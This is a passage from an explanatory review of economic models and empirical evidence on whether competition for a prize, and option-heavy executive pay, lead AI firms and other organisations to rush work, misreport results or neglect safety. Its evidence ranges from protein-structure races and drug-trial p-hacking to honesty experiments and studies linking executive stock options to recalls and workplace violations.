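Nobody has measured the strength of the contest, and Gan chose κ to fit an assumed speed. With half of the companies' computing power going to research, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent. Impatience and the shared danger explain 0.75 percent of that, and κ has to explain the rest. The 8.3 percent therefore can't be evidence that the contest makes real companies hurry.

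The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75 percent, the hurdle that fits the same research share is only 1.7 percent. Removing the contest first then closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 91 percent, and removing it second closes only 20 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, the companies would put more than half their computing power into research even if arriving first won nothing.

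This makes it very hard to infer how strong the contest is from how fast the industry moves. Companies may move fast because they are chasing a prize, or just because they think the danger is small. An expected payoff could contribute to that belief, but the model takes everyone's estimate of the danger as given.

### More firms, and racing at a loss

Gan's hurdle rises from 5.0 percent with two companies to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, if the prize and each company's other value stay the same. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two companies to 81 percent with four. These figures assume that each company contributes a smaller part of the danger as others join. If each company's own danger stays fixed instead, companies may do less research as others join, but the total danger still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover up to five companies.

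Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources toward speed, which raises the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new company brings its own computing power. The agreement between the two models is reassuring, though in both, firms hurry because arriving first has value.

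Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms race at an expected loss once their number passes a critical point. An invented example shows why. Suppose success is worth $100 billion to the first firm to achieve it, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion. If one firm develops the technology alone, the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent, so its rival expects to lose $60 billion by staying out. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 65 percent, but the rival has an even chance of being first in the remaining 35 percent of cases, which is worth $17.5 billion. Its expected loss is then $65 billion minus $17.5 billion, or $47.5 billion. The rival therefore joins, although both firms would be better off if nobody built the technology.

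A firm in this position can race without believing that the race is a good bet. This weakens the argument that because the leaders of AI companies are building AI, they can't sincerely think it is so dangerous.

More resources per firm always bring the technology sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, they can also make it safer, because each firm can afford more of both speed and safety. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), favors both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The same account presents restraint by one firm as more promising than Gan does. If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan, rivals also responded somewhat to one company's restraint, but not nearly enough to match the effect of a common rule.

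### Firms that wait for each other

Competition can also make firms too slow to launch, at least from their own point of view. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can each launch a product now or test it privately first. A launch shows everyone whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. Being first brings a larger market share, which can lead both firms to launch too early. But if private tests are unreliable and the two products work in similar ways, each firm may prefer to wait and see what happens to the other's customers.

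For a given first-mover advantage, firms launch too early when the product is unlikely to be unsafe. When the risk is higher, fewer of the two firms launch than would maximize their combined profit, and when it is high enough, neither launches. Early launches are also more likely when the firms use similar technology, because getting ahead of a rival is worth most if the rival's product will also turn out to be safe. A rival with an unsafe product would have to leave the market anyway.

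Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a bad product before it does further harm. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives poor medical advice, but not a system that nobody can switch off. Few companies would want to wait for a rival's system to fail in that way in order to learn from it.

They also found cases in which each firm launches early if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait. Some AI leaders describe their own position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

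In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote that exchange and ask when two rival firms would stop advancing the technology. In their model, the danger comes from advancing it, and a firm that stops can't start again. Suppose one more step would raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival stood still. The firm will take the step if it carries a 2 percent chance of ending all profits, but wants to stop once that chance reaches 3 percent. If it stops there, its rival sees this and has no reason to continue either, so both stop. Because the firm compares percentages, its decision is the same whether profits are in the millions or trillions.

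This happy result requires each firm to see immediately what the other does and to trust it to act sensibly. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, the firms may race until disaster. If each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, they always race until disaster. At middling levels of trust, speeding up detection can initially do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

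Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms speed up, slow down and restart. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Let λ be the rate of disaster if firms race ahead of safety. With a constant λ, there are three cases:

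| Rate of disaster | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety |

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The middle band between them is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. At a rate of 0.9, which falls inside the band, both firms would prefer that they keep pace with safety, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In an example where danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety, a leader that slows down while its rival never does earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced.

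Faster safety progress and more patient firms make restraint easier. If companies train models in secret and release them after a delay, though, a company that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle band, restraint then lasts only if the delay is short enough.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and learn only about each other's strength. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model see what their rivals do and can respond, which may explain why the two findings seem to contradict each other. Both papers give some support to an inspection agreement that would reveal how fast each company was training models but little about how good those models were.

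### Which assumptions do the work?

In these models, a larger prize doesn't make firms less careful if everything else they could gain or lose grows with it. Firms become less careful when they have both more to lose by coming second and a better chance of avoiding that by hurrying. Enmity, the contested share and β all describe how much a firm loses when a rival succeeds. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models and in that of Choi and colleagues, firms hold back when they know that the danger is great enough.

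That last point is only partly reassuring, because the firms hold back to avoid a disaster that would ruin them too. Racing firms have no such common interest in stopping when the harm falls mostly on other people, as with the slow or hard-to-trace harms that companies already have little reason to test for. Firms that underestimate a shared danger will also behave as if it were small.

The models also assume that safety slows a team down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety is subtracted directly from a team's score, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide the same resources between safety and speed. Anthropic's "race to the top" instead assumes that a company can get ahead by being careful. That is probably true for failures that annoy customers every day, but much less likely to be true for rare catastrophes that no customer can check for.

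The numbers for q, κ and enmity remain guesses. Measuring them requires a contest in which researchers can observe both the prize and the quality of the work. Competition among scientists to publish first comes closer to this than anything in the AI industry.

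## Where the size of the prize can be measured, is the work hastier or less honest?

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. The prize is larger for an important protein, which brings more citations and a better journal than an obscure one. Hill and Stein chose this field because they could estimate the size of the prize from facts known before the work began and then score the quality of the work.

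A team grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them, and then builds a model that fits the X-ray data. Growing better crystals and refining the model take time, but both make the result more accurate. The team then uploads its model to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 proteins, using only the first structure released for each.

They estimated importance from facts a scientist would know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism and gene it comes from, and how many earlier papers discuss it. They started with more than 4,000 such variables and used a statistical procedure to pick the ones that best predicted how often other scientists would cite the paper in its first three years. The predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, so they are a poor guide to any one protein, though they are fairly accurate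 on average.

The quality score combines how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside while building it, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so a scientist can't inflate the score. An obscure protein can score as well as a famous one, because the score measures only how well the team did the work.

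### Rushed work on important proteins

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the less important proteins had two teams racing to publish, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the important ones. Teams typically took about 1.8 years to finish a less important protein. They finished the important ones about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

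That drop is roughly 0.4 angstroms in the resolution, or level of detail, of the X-ray data (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter). The average structure has a resolution of 2.2 angstroms, and drug design usually requires 2.5 or better, so a drop of this size can make a structure useless for that purpose. The estimate of time is less certain than the estimate of quality because the archive doesn't record how long a team spent growing its crystals.

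The same lead scientist did worse work on important proteins than on obscure ones, by about half a standard deviation, so a preference for important proteins among careless scientists can't fully explain the gap. Some of the gap could also arise because important proteins are harder to solve, although adjusting for size, which does make proteins harder, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10 percent.

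Structural genomics groups allow a stronger test of the cause. These teams are publicly funded to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins and share the results. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists, so they have much less reason to care about being first. The table shows what changes between the 10th and 90th percentiles of importance.

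| | Other scientists | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to finished model | About 2.5 months shorter | About 2 months longer |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower | About 0.3 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein use the difference in quality, about 0.4 standard deviations, as their preferred estimate of the effect of competition. They think it is probably too low, because the structural genomics groups may care a little about priority too. The remaining 0.3 could come from that concern for priority, or from difficulties that a protein's size doesn't capture. The study can't completely rule out a direct effect of importance.

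The structural genomics groups were also about a year faster on average, and their work was no worse. They often don't write a paper, which would take time without improving the structure.

In Hill and Stein's model, as in the testing model with L at zero, a bigger prize doesn't make someone without rivals hurry. It makes scientists hurry only by attracting rivals, because they all invest more in starting important projects.

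Hill and Stein also tested the effect of a rival with a survey completed by 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project likely to reach a top journal and others to imagine one likely to reach a middling journal. On average, the first group guessed a 72 percent chance of a rival and the second guessed 57 percent, both far above the share of projects that end in a recorded race.

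In a separate question, scientists were asked about a project that had either a probable rival or almost certainly none, without being told how important it was. They said they would finish in 11 months with a rival and 17 without one. With a rival, they also planned slightly fewer checks, and their score for overall care was 3.4 percent lower. This could be an underestimate, because people may not like to admit that they would skip checks. The survey was answered by 8,237 scientists across ten fields. A rival shortened the planned work in every field, but importance raised the expected competition most in structural biology.

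Structural biologists once had an informal custom that preserved the reward for solving a protein's structure without a race to solve it first. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Hill and Stein don't measure whether work was better under the custom, but their model predicts that it would be.

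### Can later work repair the damage?

Other teams eventually solved many of the rushed proteins again. Hill and Stein estimated how good the first structures would have been if structural genomics groups had made them. They found that the best later versions closed about 75 percent of the gap between the first structures' actual quality and that estimate. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1.

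The repairs were also expensive, because a team usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Suppose a scientist can produce a good structure in a year or a poor one in six months. If she rushes, someone else must later spend a full year, so the good structure takes 18 months of work instead of 12. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work since 1971 cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

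This kind of recovery is possible because a poor protein structure does little harm before someone replaces it, its quality score is public, and anyone with the money can redo the work. A company can similarly fix a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and nobody can rerun a launch that ends in catastrophe. For failures like these, the initial loss of quality is what matters, not the quarter of it that remains years later.

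### Suspicious results in drug trials

Hasty work can still be honest. Drug trials are one place to look for dishonesty, because a company can gain a lot by hiding or altering a bad result. Phase II trials test a drug on fairly few patients, and phase III trials test it on more. The US Food and Drug Administration relies mainly on phase III when it decides whether a company can sell the drug, so the stakes are higher in phase III.

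*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) covers 12,621 results from 4,977 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. It counts a result as statistically significant if a difference at least this large would appear less than 5 percent of the time when the drug worked no better than the alternative. About 35 percent of results from trials run by universities and public bodies were significant in both phase II and phase III, while the share for companies rose from 46 percent in phase II to 71 percent in phase III.

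Some of that suspicious-looking rise could be legitimate, because companies have a good reason to drop drugs that do badly in phase II. To see how much this selective continuation explained, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how likely a company was to continue after a given phase II result, and used this to calculate what share of phase III results should have been significant.

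| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of significant results from phase II to phase III | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Part of the rise that selective continuation explains | 85% | 29% |
| Unexplained rise | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

The 3.4 points for the largest companies could easily be chance, but the 18.4 points for smaller companies are unlikely to be. The number of phase III results from smaller companies also jumps at the threshold for significance, which suggests that some companies left failures out of the registry. The jump doesn't appear in the trials' secondary measurements, which matter less for approval. However, Adda and colleagues found no narrow spike of results just past the threshold, so there is little sign that companies commonly made near misses look significant.

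Part of the unexplained 18.4-point excess may have a cause other than misconduct. The calculation assumes that a drug will do about as well in phase III as in a similar phase II trial, but phase III trials enroll more patients, which makes a real benefit easier to detect. Trial size does not as easily explain why the excess is so much larger at small companies.

Large companies can also earn a great deal from a successful drug, so the prize alone can't explain the difference. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose. They didn't measure reputation, but this fits the testing model, in which a developer takes more care when it has something else to lose. Large companies were also more willing to abandon a drug after a weak phase II result, probably because they had other projects to spend the money on.

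The registry may help keep companies honest. Ottaviani says in The Medicine Maker's *A Matter of Trust* that nobody can take the integrity of trial data for granted, but people can rely on the discipline ClinicalTrials.gov imposes. This supports Askell and colleagues' view that drug companies behave fairly well because outsiders penalize them for carelessness.

### Do people lie more when there is more money in it?

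Economists often study lying with a die. A participant rolls it in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a large group that reports an average of 5 almost certainly includes liars.

Researchers have run 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If each point on the die paid $1, honest people would earn $3.50 on average, people who always reported a six would earn $6, and the typical participant would earn about $4.10. Making the payoffs as much as 500 times larger had little effect on how much people lied.

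People may hold back from lying because a high number looks suspicious. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, compared the usual game with a version that removed this worry. Participants chose a number in their heads, rolled the die and reported whether the two matched. Nobody could prove a lie even by watching the roll. People lied more in this version, and more still when the reward was larger. Kajackaite and Gneezy concluded that many people tell the truth until the reward outweighs their discomfort with lying.

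The question is still open, and in April 2026 Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered another experiment on whether incentives affect lying about a die roll (*Incentives and lying in the cheating game*). Larger stakes tend to increase lying in games where the lie changes what another player earns, but those games are harder to interpret because a player may lie in order to earn more than the other person.

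The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory is *Civic honesty around the globe*, in which Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An assistant posing as a tourist would approach the counter of a bank or post office, say the wallet had been lying outside and ask an employee to take care of it, according to WJCT's *What Dropping 17,000 Wallets Around The Globe Can Teach Us About Honesty*. The researchers then counted how many employees contacted the owner.

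Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with $13.45. Witnesses and security cameras made no difference, according to Scientific American. In three countries the team also tested wallets with about $94, and employees reported 72 percent of them. In those countries, the reporting rate was about ten percentage points higher than for wallets with $13.45, according to The Economist, so comparing 72 percent with the worldwide 51 percent would exaggerate the effect. Neither professional economists nor other people had predicted that more money would make people more honest.

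A larger sum is more tempting to keep, but it is also a bigger loss for the owner. According to PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*, employees were also more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which is valuable to its owner but worthless to a thief, so they seem to have cared about the owner's loss. Maréchal told the University of Michigan that not wanting to see oneself as a thief can also matter more than money.

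### Rivalry or greed?

Bigger prizes led to worse protein structures but usually not to more lying about die rolls. These findings are compatible because the situations differ. A person reporting a die roll has no rival or deadline, while a biologist may lose most of the credit by waiting another month. Lying about a roll also means knowingly saying something false, whereas a biologist who stops refining a protein model can honestly believe it is good enough and not feel dishonest.

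A large prize seems to lower quality mainly by attracting rivals and making people hurry, and less by tempting them to lie. The evidence that rivalry lowers quality is fairly good, since it includes both the structural genomics comparison and a randomized survey. The evidence that temptation matters less is weaker, because the sums in these experiments are small and Kajackaite and Gneezy found that people do lie more for more money when nobody can expose the lie.

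According to Hill and Stein, another field would show the same pattern only if people agree in advance on which projects are valuable, those who come second lose a lot, and quality comes from steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs. AI companies clearly agree on what they are pursuing. Nobody has measured how much they lose by coming second, which is the contested share in Gan's model. Steady work improves testing and the repair of known faults, so haste probably harms these parts of safety most. Extra months help less with problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

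The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI companies. Hill and Stein compared proteins whose papers they expected to reach the 63rd and 31st percentiles of citations, which is nothing like the difference between a $10 billion company and a $1 trillion one. A biologist also keeps most of the credit for a poor structure, whereas a serious accident could put an AI company out of business, which should make it more careful. But biologists rushed even though the archive would publish their quality scores, and no comparable archive publishes safety scores for AI models.

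The experiments on lying are even less like a company, where many people share a decision and nobody has to feel fully responsible for it. But they do suggest where to look for dishonesty. An employee who would never fake a test result might still stop testing early or leave a worrying result out of a report, especially if no outsider could find out.

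## Does option-like pay make executives take more risk and neglect safety?

The biologists who rushed their work were competing for credit. The executives who decide how long a company tests a product usually hold both shares and stock options in it, and the two can reward opposite decisions.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and its chief executive must choose between two projects. The cautious project is certain to raise the price to $110. The bold one has an equal chance of raising it to $200 or lowering it to $10, for an average of $105. The table compares a share with an option to buy one at $100 and an option to buy one at $1.

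| | Worth after the cautious project | Average worth after the bold project | Delta | Vega |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A share | $110 | $105 | $1.00 | $0 |
| An option to buy at $100 | $10 | $50 | $0.68 | $1.13 |
| An option to buy at $1 | $109 | $104 | $1.00 | $0 |

Delta is how much the holder's wealth changes when the share price moves by one percent. Vega is how much it changes when the share's annual volatility rises by one percentage point. These figures come from the Black–Scholes formula, the standard way to value an option. They assume options that last ten years, annual share volatility of 30 percent, and no dividends or interest.

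On average, a shareholder makes $5 more from the cautious project. The holder of the option at $100 makes five times as much from the bold one, because the option pays $100 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The option at $1 is deep "in the money", meaning that the share price is far above the price its holder would pay. Its holder would lose nearly everything if the share price fell to $10, and so, like the shareholder, makes $5 more on average from the cautious project. An option holder who cares only about average pay would choose the bold project if the option's price for buying a share were above $20.

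An option's effect on risk-taking can change over time. Most companies set the purchase price at the share price on the day they grant the option, so a new option is like the one at $100. If the shares then rise a hundredfold, it becomes like the one at $1, and its holder has little more reason to gamble than a shareholder does.

### Options can also make a manager cautious

Most people dislike risk, especially when much of their wealth depends on one company. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, explain that because of this, options have two opposing effects, which the economist Stephen Ross analyzed in 2004. The "convexity effect" encourages risk-taking, because an option gains value when the share price swings more widely.

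The "magnification effect" discourages risk-taking. In the example, an option to buy a share at $100 is worth about $36 today, so $1 million buys about 27,000 options but only 10,000 shares. If the share price falls by 1 percent, the shares lose $10,000 and the options lose nearly $19,000. An executive who worries about losses therefore has more reason to keep the share price steady when holding options instead of shares.

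*Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?* (Carpenter, 2000) models how a risk-averse manager would invest if paid with an option on the assets under management. The manager sometimes takes less risk than when investing personal money. Granting the manager more options reduces the risk further.

The two projects illustrate this. Suppose a manager has $1 million in savings and values every doubling of wealth equally, so going from $1 million to $2 million is as good as going from $2 million to $4 million. The manager also holds options to buy shares at $100.

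| Options held | Wealth after the cautious project | Wealth after the bold project | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2 million | $11 million or $1 million | Bold |
| 1 million | $11 million | $101 million or $1 million | Cautious |

With 100,000 options, this manager values the bold project as much as a guaranteed $3.3 million, which is more than the $2 million the cautious project brings. With a million options, the manager values the bold project as much as a guaranteed $10 million, but the cautious one brings $11 million. The larger grant makes the manager more careful because even the cautious project now brings a fortune, which the bold one might lose.

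Money outside the company weakens this caution. If the manager with a million options had $2 million in savings, the bold project would be the better choice again. An executive who has sold a lot of shares may therefore be bolder than one whose whole fortune is still in the company.

In Carpenter's model, the manager also takes more and more risk as the assets' value approaches zero, because the option will be worthless unless they gain a lot.

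If all else is equal, more vega should never make an executive more cautious. But an ordinary option grant raises delta as well as vega, so we can't tell from theory whether the grant makes an executive bolder.

### A rule that made options look expensive

Until 2005, most American companies could report a new option as costing them nothing, because they counted only the gap between the share price on the day of the grant and the price at which the option let its holder buy a share. They usually set the two prices equal. An accounting rule called FAS 123R then required them to report what the option was worth. A company that granted a million options at $100 would report a cost of about $36 million, spread over the years in which its executives earned them. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, cite an estimate that the change could reduce a company's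 profit by 5 to 86 percent.

The rule is useful as a natural experiment because it changed the accounting cost of options but not how they reward executives. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking*, found that options fell on average by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay, and that companies facing larger accounting charges cut them more. The size of the cut was generally unrelated to a company's research spending or other signs that it benefited from taking risks. This makes it less likely that companies cut options because they wanted a more cautious chief executive.

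Companies partly replaced the options with bonuses and restricted shares, which executives can't sell until they meet certain conditions. Vega therefore fell sharply while delta changed much less, so the rule is a fairly close test of the effect of vega alone.

If vega makes executives bolder, they should have become more cautious after the rule. Hayes and colleagues found little sign of this in companies' investments, finances or overall risk. They concluded that companies had used so many options largely because of the favorable accounting, not mainly to encourage risk-taking.

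Bakke, Mahmudi and colleagues (2016) reached a different conclusion about oil and gas producers in *The causal effect of option pay on corporate risk management*. These companies can hedge against falling prices, for example by agreeing today on a price for oil they will deliver next year. After the rule took effect, companies that had to cut option pay hedged much more than companies that had not used options or had already counted their cost.

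In a 2013 draft, Bakke and colleagues estimated that hedging increased by 13.6 percent of annual production, compared with about 22 percent hedged beforehand. That is a large increase, but the draft covered only 42 companies. The two comparison groups had ten and seven companies, with Apache and Anadarko in both, so a few unusual companies could have affected the result a lot.

Carline and colleagues found that the rule made companies' mix of businesses less risky. They estimated the risk of each business a company ran from other companies that operated only in that business, then combined the estimates. By this measure, total risk fell about 8.3 percent at the companies with the largest option costs, relative to the others. Executives closed riskier lines of business and opened safer ones, without much change in total investment or research spending.

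### Why the studies disagree

Bakke and colleagues point out that a company can change its hedges almost overnight, while borrowing and investment take longer to adjust. This difference in speed may partly explain the disagreement. Their unusual sample of companies probably doesn't explain it, because they got results similar to those of Hayes and colleagues when they used similar methods.

The measure of risk matters too. Many studies use the volatility of the share price, which depends heavily on the market, the industry and other things executives don't control. Carline and colleagues also note that volatility is an input to the formula for vega, so the two can be linked even if executives do nothing. Their own measure avoids this problem, but it can't detect extra risk taken within one business, such as testing the same product for less time.

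The studies could also miss a real effect because option-like incentives may have fallen less than the standard measure of vega suggests. Shue and Townsend note that many companies replaced options with shares that executives receive only if the company meets a target. Such a share pays nothing below the target and more above it, so it can encourage gambling much as an option does. By 2008, nearly 40 percent of executives' share and option awards had such conditions.

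Together, the results moderately support the idea that lower vega makes executives more cautious. But that caution probably hurt shareholders in Carline and colleagues' study, where companies moved into businesses with poorer growth prospects. Caution can also reduce financial risk without improving safety, as when an oil company hedges its oil price but doesn't make its drilling rigs safer.

### How much risk do larger grants add?

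Shue and Townsend base their natural experiment on the multi-year pay plans described earlier instead of FAS 123R. Their data cover chief executives at about 1,500 large American companies between 1992 and 2010.

For a 10 percent increase in the value of new options, share price volatility rose by 2.8 to 4.2 percent, which would take the median share's volatility from 29 percent to about 30 percent. This increase combines the effects of more vega and more delta, so for the typical chief executive the encouragement to take risks outweighed the magnification effect.

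In one check, they looked at the start of new pay cycles. Volatility rose when a new cycle brought more options but not when it brought the same number or fewer. If companies had simply timed their pay cycles to coincide with risky new products, volatility should have risen in both cases.

More borrowing explained nearly half of the increase in volatility. When a company worth $100 million loses a tenth of its value, its owners lose 10 percent if it has no debt and 20 percent if it owes $50 million. A chief executive can therefore make the shares more volatile by borrowing, without changing how anyone else in the company works. The effect on investment was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

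The effect on volatility was three to five times as large when the new options made up a large share of a chief executive's total options. It also seemed about twice as large in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to change a company's risk, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

These results come mostly from increases of 10 to 15 percent. Shue and Townsend warn that a very large grant could make an undiversified executive more cautious, as in Carpenter's model, so multiplying their estimate by a hundred would not reliably predict the effect of a hundred times as many options. The volatility of large companies' shares stayed roughly stable over the period even though the use of options surged and then declined, so other influences on risk must have been at least as important.

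### Recalls

Borrowing and share prices are only indirect evidence about safety. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study of product recalls by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak. They followed 386 chief executives of FDA-regulated companies in the US from 2004 to 2011. When options made up a larger share of a chief executive's pay over two years, the company was more likely to have a recall in the following year.

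They suggest that options lead chief executives to favor aggressiveness over thoroughness, which results in more mistakes in design, production and distribution. The pay came before the recall, which supports this explanation. But the study isn't a natural experiment, and companies with fast-changing products may both grant more options and make more mistakes. A recall can also be a sign of care if another company would have left the faulty product on sale.

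The link was strongest for new chief executives, weaker for long-serving ones, and almost absent for founders. Wowak and colleagues think that chief executives become more cautious over time and that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout.

A less flattering explanation for the founders is that they often own a large block of shares already, so a new grant of options changes their incentives very little. Shue and Townsend's finding about chief executives who already held many options fits this account. If a founder sells most of those shares, restraint that came from owning them would end, whereas devotion to the company might last.

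### Workplace violations

*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) matches chief executives' pay with a database of penalties above $5,000 for unsafe workplaces, wage violations and other breaches of employment law. The data cover 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018, a total of 17,831 company-years. The average company had 0.4 violations a year and paid $148,000 in penalties.

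Chircop and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's vega was associated with 6.7 percent more violations and 5.5 percent larger penalties. Delta made no clear difference. They compared each company with itself in other years, so permanent differences between companies can't explain the result.

The effect is small. Vega is on a logarithmic scale, so a one-standard-deviation increase means almost five times as much vega. For the average company, 6.7 percent more violations would be about one extra violation every 37 years. The total harm to society could still be large if many companies behaved this way, and some violations are much more serious than others.

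Chircop and colleagues used FAS 123R as a stronger test. They compared the third of companies with the highest option costs to the third with the lowest, before and after the rule. Violations and penalties fell in the high-cost group relative to the low-cost group, which suggests that vega was at least partly a cause.

They also examined how a chief executive's pay could lead to workplace violations. The link between vega and violations was stronger at companies that had made unusually deep cuts in spending per employee, had shed many workers or had high production per employee. Without such cuts, vega had no clear effect. This fits the idea that a chief executive with more to gain from risk squeezes budgets and staff, which leads to violations.

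The evidence for the first of these steps is weaker than it sounds. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Chircop and colleagues used general overheads, such as sales and administration, as a stand-in. A company that cut only its advertising could therefore be counted as having cut safety spending. The database also includes only violations that regulators found, and the sample leaves out mining and construction, two of the more dangerous industries.

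The link between vega and violations was weaker when a company's directors were less busy, which suggests that closer supervision of the chief executive helped. Companies with more violations were also more profitable, which may help explain why boards tolerate pay that encourages violations.

A 2022 conference paper, *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, found a similar pattern for injuries. Companies had more injuries when managers had higher vega and fewer when managers had higher delta. This fits the opening example, in which a share rewards the cautious project and a new option rewards the gamble. But the result is only a correlation, and Chircop and colleagues did not find the same benefit from delta.

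Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn studied how executives react to a newly discovered danger, using companies whose risks rose unexpectedly because of exposure to carcinogens. According to Hayes and colleagues, the executives who reduced risk were those with high delta, low vega and options deep in the money. But Bakke and colleagues describe the response as less borrowing, less research and more cash in reserve. These steps protect a company from the cost of lawsuits without necessarily protecting anyone from the carcinogen.

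Researchers also consider options when they study misreported profits. A chief executive with high vega, meaning pay that gains value as the stock becomes more volatile, benefits from risky misreporting much as from a risky project.

### Options for ordinary staff seem to reduce injuries

Options do not always seem to make people careless. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* that companies that granted more options to employees below the executive level had lower injury rates. They again used FAS 123R, along with a second statistical method, to test for cause and effect, and concluded that the options themselves made workplaces safer.

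Their first explanation is retention. Employees usually have to stay for several years before they can use their options, so they have a reason not to leave, and experienced workers know the equipment and its dangers. If this is right, options should help most where workers can easily find another job, and the effect was stronger at companies with higher labor mobility.

Their second explanation is that options encourage cooperation. One worker's care has almost no effect on the share price. An employee who owns a ten-thousandth of a company's shares gains only $100 by preventing a $1 million accident. But when everyone holds options, workers have a reason to help one another and to object when a colleague takes a dangerous shortcut. Chen and colleagues found a stronger effect at companies where workers could more easily leave the effort to others, which is where cooperation should make the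 most difference.

A 2022 version of the study by Chen and colleagues also suggested that options help companies that are short of cash, because paying partly in options leaves more money for training and equipment. The effect was stronger at companies short of cash and weaker where unions were strong. Unions may already provide some of the same benefits by helping employees to stay and to raise complaints together.

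Ordinary workers also bear the harm themselves. A chief executive who cuts the maintenance budget works far from the machines, but the people who operate them could lose a hand if one fails. This could explain why options don't lead workers to take more physical risks, since no likely gain in the share price would make up for a serious injury. But it can't explain why options reduce injuries, because workers without options face the same danger.

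A more worrying possibility is that employees with options may stop reporting accidents because they would lose money from a scandal, which would make a workplace look safer without improving it. Human Resources Online describes research by Shivaram Rajgopal of Columbia Business School and two colleagues on companies that misreported their finances. These companies granted their staff more options during the misreporting, and those that did so were more likely to avoid accusations from whistleblowers. Rajgopal said that companies compensate employees for not speaking up.

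Chen and colleagues tested whether a fall in whistleblowing about safety explained their result and ruled it out, which makes it more likely that safety really improved. But an injury is hard to hide from the person who has it, whereas only a few people, all of whom hold options, may know about a false account or a withheld test result.

Giving staff shares seems to have a similar benefit. A research brief from Rutgers (2024) links employee stock ownership plans, which give staff shares instead of options, to safer workplaces, with an effect close in size to that of a union. Since shares, unlike options, don't automatically gain value when volatility rises, the benefit of staff options probably comes from ownership and retention rather than a preference for volatility.

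The findings about chief executives and ordinary staff are hard to reconcile because both groups lost options under the same rule. Chircop and colleagues found fewer violations after 2005 at companies with high option costs, but Chen and colleagues' results imply that a company that cut its staff's options in those years should have had more injuries. Both can be true, since many of the violations concerned wages or discrimination rather than injuries, and a company may have cut executives' options more than its staff's. A study that separated the two kinds of cut and measured the same harm for both would be much more informative.

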